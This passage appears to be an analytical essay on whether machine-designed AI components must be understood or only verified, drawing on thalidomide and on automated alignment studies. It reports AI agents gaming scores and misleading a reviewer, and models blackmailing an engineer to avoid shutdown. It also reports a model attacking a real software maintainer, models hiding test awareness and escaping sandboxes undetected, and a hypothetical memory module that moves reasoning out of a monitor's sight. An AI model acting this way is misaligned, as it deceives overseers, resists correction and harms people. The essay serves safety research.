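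Even a behavior that is easy to name can be hard to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research has to rely on indirect measures. A test of honesty covers a model's answers to particular questions, and someone must then judge what those answers imply about its honesty elsewhere. People have no clear criteria for such judgments and make systematic mistakes in them. How much this matters depends on the behavior. A test of whether a model gives dangerous instructions measures almost exactly what people care about, while a test of power seeking in text adventure games is much less direct.

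### Checking before and during use

Suppose a model fails in one conversation out of 100,000. A run of 3,000 tests has only a 3% chance of including a failure. If the developer then releases the model to a small group of users who have a million conversations with it, the model will fail in about ten of them. *Monitoring*, which means checking a system while people use it, may catch one of these failures. The developer can then *roll back* to an earlier version and add the failure to the tests. On this view, verification continues as long as the system is in use.

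Some components are easier to roll back than others. Engineers can replace a faulty matrix multiplication kernel without changing anything else. But a faulty optimizer has shaped every weight by the time anyone notices a problem, so replacing it in the code doesn't fix the existing model. The developer has to return to a model trained without it, and must have kept one that is good enough to use.

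The most important check on very capable AI may be impossible because, as Bowkis and colleagues stress, nobody can safely give a system a real opportunity to cause serious harm and see what it does. Rollback can't undo a catastrophe either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that such tests are off-limits, but replies in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that people often predict behavior they have never tested. For example, before he hands a butcher knife to a man he knows, he can be confident that the man won't stab him. This is a fair point, but people have a lifetime of experience with other human beings, and far less with models trained by a new machine-designed method.

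Several checks can also provide less assurance than they seem to. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each of ten checks. If the checks are independent, its chance of passing all ten is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and the model passes every check when the assumption is false, its chance of passing all ten is about 5%. Bowkis and colleagues worry that AI-generated safety research will contain many hidden connections of this kind. Using separate teams with different methods would reduce the problem, although the teams might still share an assumption without noticing.

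### Thalidomide's second approval

Regulators already accept some medicines without knowing how they work. The US Code of Federal Regulations (1997) required labels to disclose if a drug's mode of action was unknown, but the drug could still be sold.

Thalidomide is a hard test of this policy. It went on sale in West Germany in the 1950s as a sedative. By the time Germany and other countries withdrew it in 1961 and 1962, some 10,000 children had been born with defects, especially of the limbs (*Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*). A few years later, a doctor reported that it helped patients with an inflammatory complication of leprosy, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for this use in July 1998. The FDA (1998) reported that in controlled trials, skin lesions improved in at least 70–80% of patients who took thalidomide,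 compared with about 25% of those who took a placebo.

*Thalidomide use in the US* describes the strict monitoring that came with the approval. Every prescribing doctor, pharmacist and patient had to enroll in a program. Sexually active women who could become pregnant had to use two methods of birth control, test negative for pregnancy within 24 hours before starting treatment, and take further tests during it. About 124,000 patients had taken part by the end of 2004.

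Boston University's *Evaluation of the Thalidomide Fetal Exposure Prevention Program (Thalidomide Survey)* enrolled 26,655 patients in its compulsory phase and received no reports of pregnancy. About 1,600 of them were women who could become pregnant. By the 3/n rule, the true pregnancy rate among these women was probably below 0.2%, if they reported accurately and were typical of later patients.

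Researchers first showed in 2010 that thalidomide binds to a protein called cereblon, according to *Thalidomide Inhibits Human iPSC Mesendoderm Differentiation by Modulating CRBN-dependent Degradation of SALL4*. By then, doctors had relied on trials and monitoring for twelve years without knowing this.

The case supports the argument from verification, but the conditions were favorable. People knew from the earlier disaster which harm to look for, a simple test could detect a pregnancy, and patients could stop taking the drug. Monitoring also depends on people carrying it out. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* reports that some pregnant women there still take the drug.

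Thalidomide's first launch gives reason to doubt the fourth premise. Rats and mice had tolerated very high doses, which encouraged the manufacturer (Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape 2018, *Unlocking a dark past*). Mice do not develop the typical birth defects even at 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while 0.5 milligrams is enough in humans (*Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy*). Cereblon is slightly different in rodents, which helps to explain why.

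### AI agents against ten alignment failures

The best evidence from alignment research itself comes from two Anthropic projects in which AI agents searched for training methods. The agents chose between these methods, which are learning components, mainly by their scores.

Chen and colleagues had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work in parallel on each of their ten failures for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, have a monitoring program approve the code, and train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's scores and code.

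The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a benchmark has closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares before taking a root. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 0% of three gaps therefore scores 0, not 60%. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best score for each failure:

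| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
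| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Some of these benchmarks were close to the originals, such as the one for power seeking, which used other games from the same collection. A harder check was Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents new scenarios and questions the model under test. The methods did better than no training in almost all of these audits, and they worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the gains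 did not generalize.

A search can damage whatever its evaluator doesn't measure well. The trained models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues explain that their check on general ability would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points, so it can rule out only larger drops.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

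The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed proposals. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the suspected cases, so the agents and their reviewer may share blind spots.

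Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method and the reasons for it, which it could not change after seeing the score. Chen and colleagues wanted people to be able to understand what each agent had tried and why, but nobody had to test whether the stated reasons were correct. Most of the methods were also familiar. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, an established technique that trains a model to favor the better of two answers. The study is therefore good evidence that agents can use scores to find useful methods, but weak evidence about relying on methods people can't understand.

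In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The 65% may be somewhat too high, because the agent had been optimizing for the same Petri audit. The fourth premise requires such gains to survive extensive further training on other tasks, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of theirs do.

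### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, studied a small-scale version of this problem earlier in 2026. A model with half a billion weights labels training examples imperfectly, and a model with four billion weights learns from those labels. Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the larger one would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. If the larger model reaches 75% with the small model's labels, it has recovered three quarters of the gap and scores 0.75.

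Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. They reached 0.97 in five days, which cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23.

The best method also worked on mathematics and coding. Another worked on mathematics but failed on coding because it relied on the larger model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system. The gain was only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they had not elicited clear enough preferences from the model for the method to use.

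The agents found several ways to game the score. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. Others changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct labels from whether the score rose. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so it could ignore the small model's labels. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they fixed the loopholes, the agents found new ones. Methods that exploited patterns in the data also passed tests on different or harder problems of the same type. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing discoveries on entirely new datasets.

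Wen and colleagues report that people can still understand the agents' methods, and that this takes far less time than inventing them would. But they call some of the ideas alien. One method keeps only half of the training examples, chosen largely by how well their labels fit the way the larger model groups examples internally. They expect that agents rewarded only for results will produce ideas that are hard to verify. Science would then be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". They suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow.

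### Evaluating outputs and processes

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To judge a textbook on string theory, a physicist can check its claims, while someone else may have to rely on peer review and the authors' reputations. Most judgments combine both kinds of evaluation. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one, so the same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence.

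A score of 0.97 means less if the agent extracted the test labels, so people who rely on verification have to examine how a search reached its result. They can do this without knowing why the component works. Chen and colleagues did it with programs that read the agents' code and reasoning.

Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can judge by a single number, as in the two Anthropic projects. He is also fairly optimistic about experimental alignment research in general. Its results need interpretation, but so do those of physics and biology, which have a good record, and experiments on AI models are much faster. He is more doubtful about questions that people can't settle by experiment or formal proof before they have to act on the answer. These include which dangers to prepare for and whether the evidence makes a convincing case that a system is safe.

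Bowkis and colleagues see less of a divide between these kinds of research, because even an apparently clear-cut test depends on judgments about which behaviors to look for and how to interpret them. Carlsmith agrees that the overall case for a system's safety depends partly on such judgment, but he expects that experiments could take people most of the way to AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts.

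He does not extend this view to superintelligence, which he thinks people could probably build safely only if they deeply understood what they were doing. But he adds that AI systems, rather than people, might have that understanding, because AI systems would be doing the building by then.

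## The argument that alignment also needs understanding

People who think that verification is not enough mostly doubt that a system which passes its checks will keep passing them. Their case has three premises:

1. People will use machine-designed components in conditions that nobody tested.
2. Tests alone do not show where a component stops working, but knowing why it works can.
3. Some failures of alignment may be too costly to learn from.

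If all three are true, someone should understand at least some components before anyone relies on them. This conclusion doesn't cover a component that people use only in the ways it was tested, or one whose failures have minor consequences. It also doesn't specify how much understanding is enough.

### Conditions that nobody tested

People often reuse components under new conditions. HybridNorm, for example, worked in a language model with 1.2 billion weights, but a model with 3 billion failed to train with it. Safety training can also fail when conditions change. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause in Claude 4. Nearly all of that model's safety training had consisted of chats with a user, without any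 software tools. That had been enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but it was not enough once the models worked as agents that used tools.

A model can also behave differently if it notices that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for signs of this before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese-language news report by 凤凰网科技 on the institute's findings. Models don't always mention such suspicions. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report by the think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

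The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because it suspected a test. If it suspected tests just as often in real use, its suspicion might make no difference. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses more direct evidence. Using interpretability tools, Anthropic found that test awareness had shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

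Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, passing a million tests shows only that failures are rare in situations the model classifies as tests. The first premise is therefore well supported, both for ordinary components and for safety training.

### Whether explanations reveal the limits

Kutasov and colleagues also provide evidence on the second premise. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on invented dilemmas that resembled the ones in the test. About 10,000 examples of declining to misbehave lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also reasoned about its values lowered it to 3%, and a larger set of these to about 1%.

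The researchers then trained the model on examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These examples looked quite different from the test, but 3 million tokens of them worked about as well as 85 million tokens of the earlier dilemmas.

The two methods therefore looked equally good on the test, but the advice data did better in a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone there. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on data similar to a test can hide misalignment without removing much of it.

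However, a second set of tests, not an explanation, distinguished the two methods. A defender of verification can reasonably cite the study as a reason to test more widely.

Understanding helped the researchers decide what to try. They considered three possible causes of the blackmail: the safety training had accidentally rewarded it, training for other abilities had produced it as a side effect, or the safety training had a gap. In a gap, the model would fall back on what it had learned from human writing, including stories about dangerous AIs. The researchers came to favor the third explanation. If it is right, the model should behave worse when a test gives the AI a name other than Claude, and it did. Stories about well-behaved AIs should also help, even if they never mention blackmail. A large set of such stories, combined with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement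 of how Claude should act), lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The researchers understood the cause of the problem better than they understood why their fix worked. They don't fully know why documents about the constitution work better than chats with the same content, and they acknowledge that such gaps limit their ability to predict what the methods will do in new settings. The "why" in their title refers to the reasons for good behavior that they taught the model, not to why the methods work.

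Lion is a clearer example of an explanation revealing a limit, because people can calculate its bound on the weights before they train a network. Tests with a small weight decay would not have revealed the limit, because the weights would not have come near it. The compact proofs about small transformers also relied on knowledge of a mechanism to cover millions of untested inputs.

But Lion's theory does not predict which learning rate will make training fail. An explanation reveals limits only in what it describes, and people may not know whether it covers the limit that matters. The second premise is therefore true of some explanations and some limits, which makes explanations valuable but does not guarantee that they will reveal the limit that matters.

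### Failures too costly to learn from

Scientists often recover from mistakes because later results expose them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

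AI-written research could make such errors harder to find. An AI agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. Training agents to win human approval could also mean that the mistakes that remain are mainly ones reviewers tend to miss.

Separate checks can also fail together if they all assume the same widely accepted explanation and it is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers on a new model's safety that all assume the persona selection model, roughly the theory that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the blackmail relies on a similar picture. Testing such an explanation becomes more important as more safety work depends on it.

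So far, people have been able to learn from serious failures. AISI (2026) reported that in July, models in its cybersecurity tests acted against real people outside the tests. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, and researchers later recreated the situation in simulations to study it. Kutasov and colleagues say that a tendency to blackmail is not yet catastrophic because models are not capable enough.

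The third premise is therefore mainly about more capable systems, and nobody can confirm it by waiting for a catastrophe. Even a small probability of one could justify caution. When a failure would cost $1 trillion, a $50 million study of a component pays for itself if it lowers the chance of failure by more than 1 in 20,000. But nobody can measure such a small change in the risk.

People can learn from mild failures only if they notice them, which may be getting harder. AISI had models try to escape from simulated *sandboxes*, environments that restrict what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The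 tested model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

### A memory module that passes every test

Many models write out a *chain of thought*, the text in which they work through a problem before answering, and monitors can often read this text in addition to watching the model's actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading it can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called it a new but fragile opportunity for safety. People could lose this opportunity without noticing, as a hypothetical component shows.

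Suppose a language model has 40 layers, and each layer can do one step of a calculation. Information passes through the layers once for each token the model writes, so a problem with 400 steps that must be done in order takes at least ten passes. In a standard transformer, the only way to return a result from the last layer to the first is to write a token and read it back, so the model has to write down some of its intermediate results. People can usually read these results because the model learned to write from human text.

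Suppose an architecture search now finds a memory module that saves 4,000 numbers after each token and feeds them into the first layer for the next token. The model can carry its results forward in these numbers instead. Its accuracy on hard mathematics problems rises from 80% to 84%, and it passes every other capability test. The developer also proves that the module's gradients are correct, that it can't see future tokens, and that the saved numbers stay within a safe range.

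During training, most of the reasoning moves into the stored numbers. The model still writes fluent text but leaves out the steps that determine its answers. A monitor that used to catch 90 out of 100 planted attempts at sabotage now catches 40. The developer doesn't repeat the monitoring test, because nobody expected a memory module to affect monitoring.

Readable reasoning was a by-product in the old model, which had nowhere else to put intermediate results. The specification never included it, so nothing in the search favored preserving it.

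Someone who investigated why the module helped could have foreseen the loss. They would have found that the gain was largest on problems with many sequential steps, and that erasing the stored numbers between tokens removed it. These results would have suggested that the model was reasoning in the numbers, even if the investigator didn't know what any of the 4,000 numbers meant.

The developer could also have caught the problem by repeating the sabotage test. Once people know that a property matters, they can add it to the specification and verify it. Understanding is most useful for properties that nobody has listed yet. Finding out why a component does better often reveals what else it changes, though it may still miss something.

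Developers already face a version of this problem. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that some changes to a model's architecture improve its ability to reason without writing anything down. This ability is an imperfect indicator of how hard a model is to monitor, since a model that can reason silently may still write out its reasoning. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. In OpenAI's own tests, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of its misbehavior than those of earlier models.

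Experts interviewed for Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues' *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about whether designs that reason outside text will become dominant. Training can also accidentally put readable reasoning at risk. OpenAI found that it had unintentionally graded some models' chains of thought during training, which could teach a model to write whatever the grader likes. After running tests, it concluded that the effect on monitoring was probably small. Redwood Research judged in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern.

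### Which components need the most understanding

The memory module was risky because it could change something important that nobody was measuring. The risk is greater still if people can't undo the change by swapping the component out. Judged in this way, components call for very different amounts of understanding, from least to most:

| Component | What could change unnoticed | What people should know first |
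|---|---|---|
| Kernel matched to a trusted one | Speed or rounding errors in untested cases | That its outputs match; no account of why it is fast |
| Activation function | How well larger networks train | The sizes and settings in which it works |
| Optimizer | Which of many possible solutions training reaches | How its settings restrict or favor certain weights |
| Memory module | Where reasoning happens and whether monitors can see it | What new paths it opens for information, and why they help |
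| Training objective | What the model learns to aim for | What behavior it rewards, including outside the tests |

A kernel whose output matches a trusted version needs the least understanding, because the trusted version serves as the specification. Anything that depends on the kernel's output stays the same, within rounding, even if nobody thought to list it.

A new training objective has no trusted output to match, and it affects what the model learns to do in every situation. If the objective rewards a model for appearing honest to a grader, the model may pass the honesty tests for the wrong reason. Removing the objective later does not undo what the model has learned.

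The order in the middle is less certain. An optimizer affects every weight, but there is little evidence that choosing Lion over AdamW changes how honest a model is. The need for explanation or proof also depends on how the algorithm is used. A new objective in a small experimental network may need no explanation, while a kernel that protects secret keys needs strong proof that it resists attackers.

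### Objections

People already rely on models with billions of weights that nobody can explain, and they manage this opacity partly by reading the models' reasoning and examining their internal states. A new component can interfere with these methods. In the memory-module example, the weights were equally opaque before and after the change, but the monitor missed 60 attempts at sabotage instead of 10. Many unexplained activation functions probably add little to the problem, since knowing the formula would not tell anyone what the trained model will do. When a component does need explaining, one explanation helps with every model that uses it, while each model's weights need their own study.

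Another objection is that explanations can be wrong and give people false confidence, as the first explanation of batch normalization did. A model's account of its own behavior can be wrong too. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the attack on the software project. In the paper's simulations, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real people. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Anyone who had accepted its reasoning might have concluded that it was safe outside simulations.

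The danger is smaller if people use explanations to choose additional tests and don't drop any existing ones. A wrong explanation then wastes some effort but leaves the other checks in place. Developers in a hurry may still be tempted to skip a test because they think they know the answer.

Demanding explanations would also slow safety work. Anthropic used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, although nobody could fully explain them. In one step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution. The rate of misbehavior was 19% without this step and about 1% with it. If Anthropic had waited for a theory that explained the difference, people would have gone on using less safe models. The same requirement would have delayed the methods that Chen and colleagues' automated researchers found.

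This is a serious problem for any strict rule, because safety training changes what a model aims for and so comes near the top of the ranking. It makes more sense to compare a new safety method with what people would otherwise use, which they may not understand any better. A method that weakens the checks, such as training close to the test, deserves more suspicion than one that does not.

Perhaps an AI system could supply the understanding, though whether that would be enough for the people relying on it is a separate dispute. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill, judging which of two AI safety research proposals is better. No benchmark can settle which proposal is better, so it used experienced researchers' opinions as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised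 their scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Keeping only the confident judgments made after discussion raised this to 68%. Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the proposals' scores, which left 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favorite in 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so it may have done no better than guessing. The researchers' 77% agreement applies only to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for clear preferences, and experts who agree can still be wrong.

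Models do much better on tasks judged by a measurable result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight research problems that required them to design a series of experiments. To reach the same score, Claude Opus 5.5 used less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best human experts. Explaining a component is partly this kind of task, because people can check whether an AI's explanation correctly predicts the result of the next experiment.

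They can't safely check a prediction about a catastrophe this way. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that an AI's argument may rely on concepts people can't follow, and that AIs with the same weights and training are likely to share mistakes. An explanation from the system that designed the component would therefore be weak evidence by itself. A system from another developer might catch more errors, but it could have learned from much of the same data.

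### Requiring less than a full explanation

One compromise is to require only that people know a component's limits. The developer would state the model sizes, data and settings in which the component works, and treat anything outside them as untested. For Lion, the developer would state the predicted limit on the weights but would not have to explain why Lion learns quickly. This rule would have prompted new tests when Claude moved from chats to using tools. It would have stopped the memory module only if the stated limits also covered effects on monitoring, because the module caused trouble in the conditions that the developer had tested.

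Evaluators could also examine the finished model more closely instead of explaining each component. Apollo Research (2026), a safety organization, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings because a deceptive model could appear harmless when it recognizes a test. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to trust AI systems with safety research that people struggle to judge. One is to understand generalization well enough to predict the results of training, and the other is to get better at evaluating the research itself. They consider both unsolved.

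Developers could instead protect particular properties, whatever the component. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests they might give up a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less readable. A company that did this alone could fall behind its competitors. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, quoted in The Stack, therefore argues that it is in everyone's interest to agree on "shared bounds for monitorability". Such a bound could have kept the memory module out of use even if nobody understood it, as long as someone measured monitorability again after adding it.
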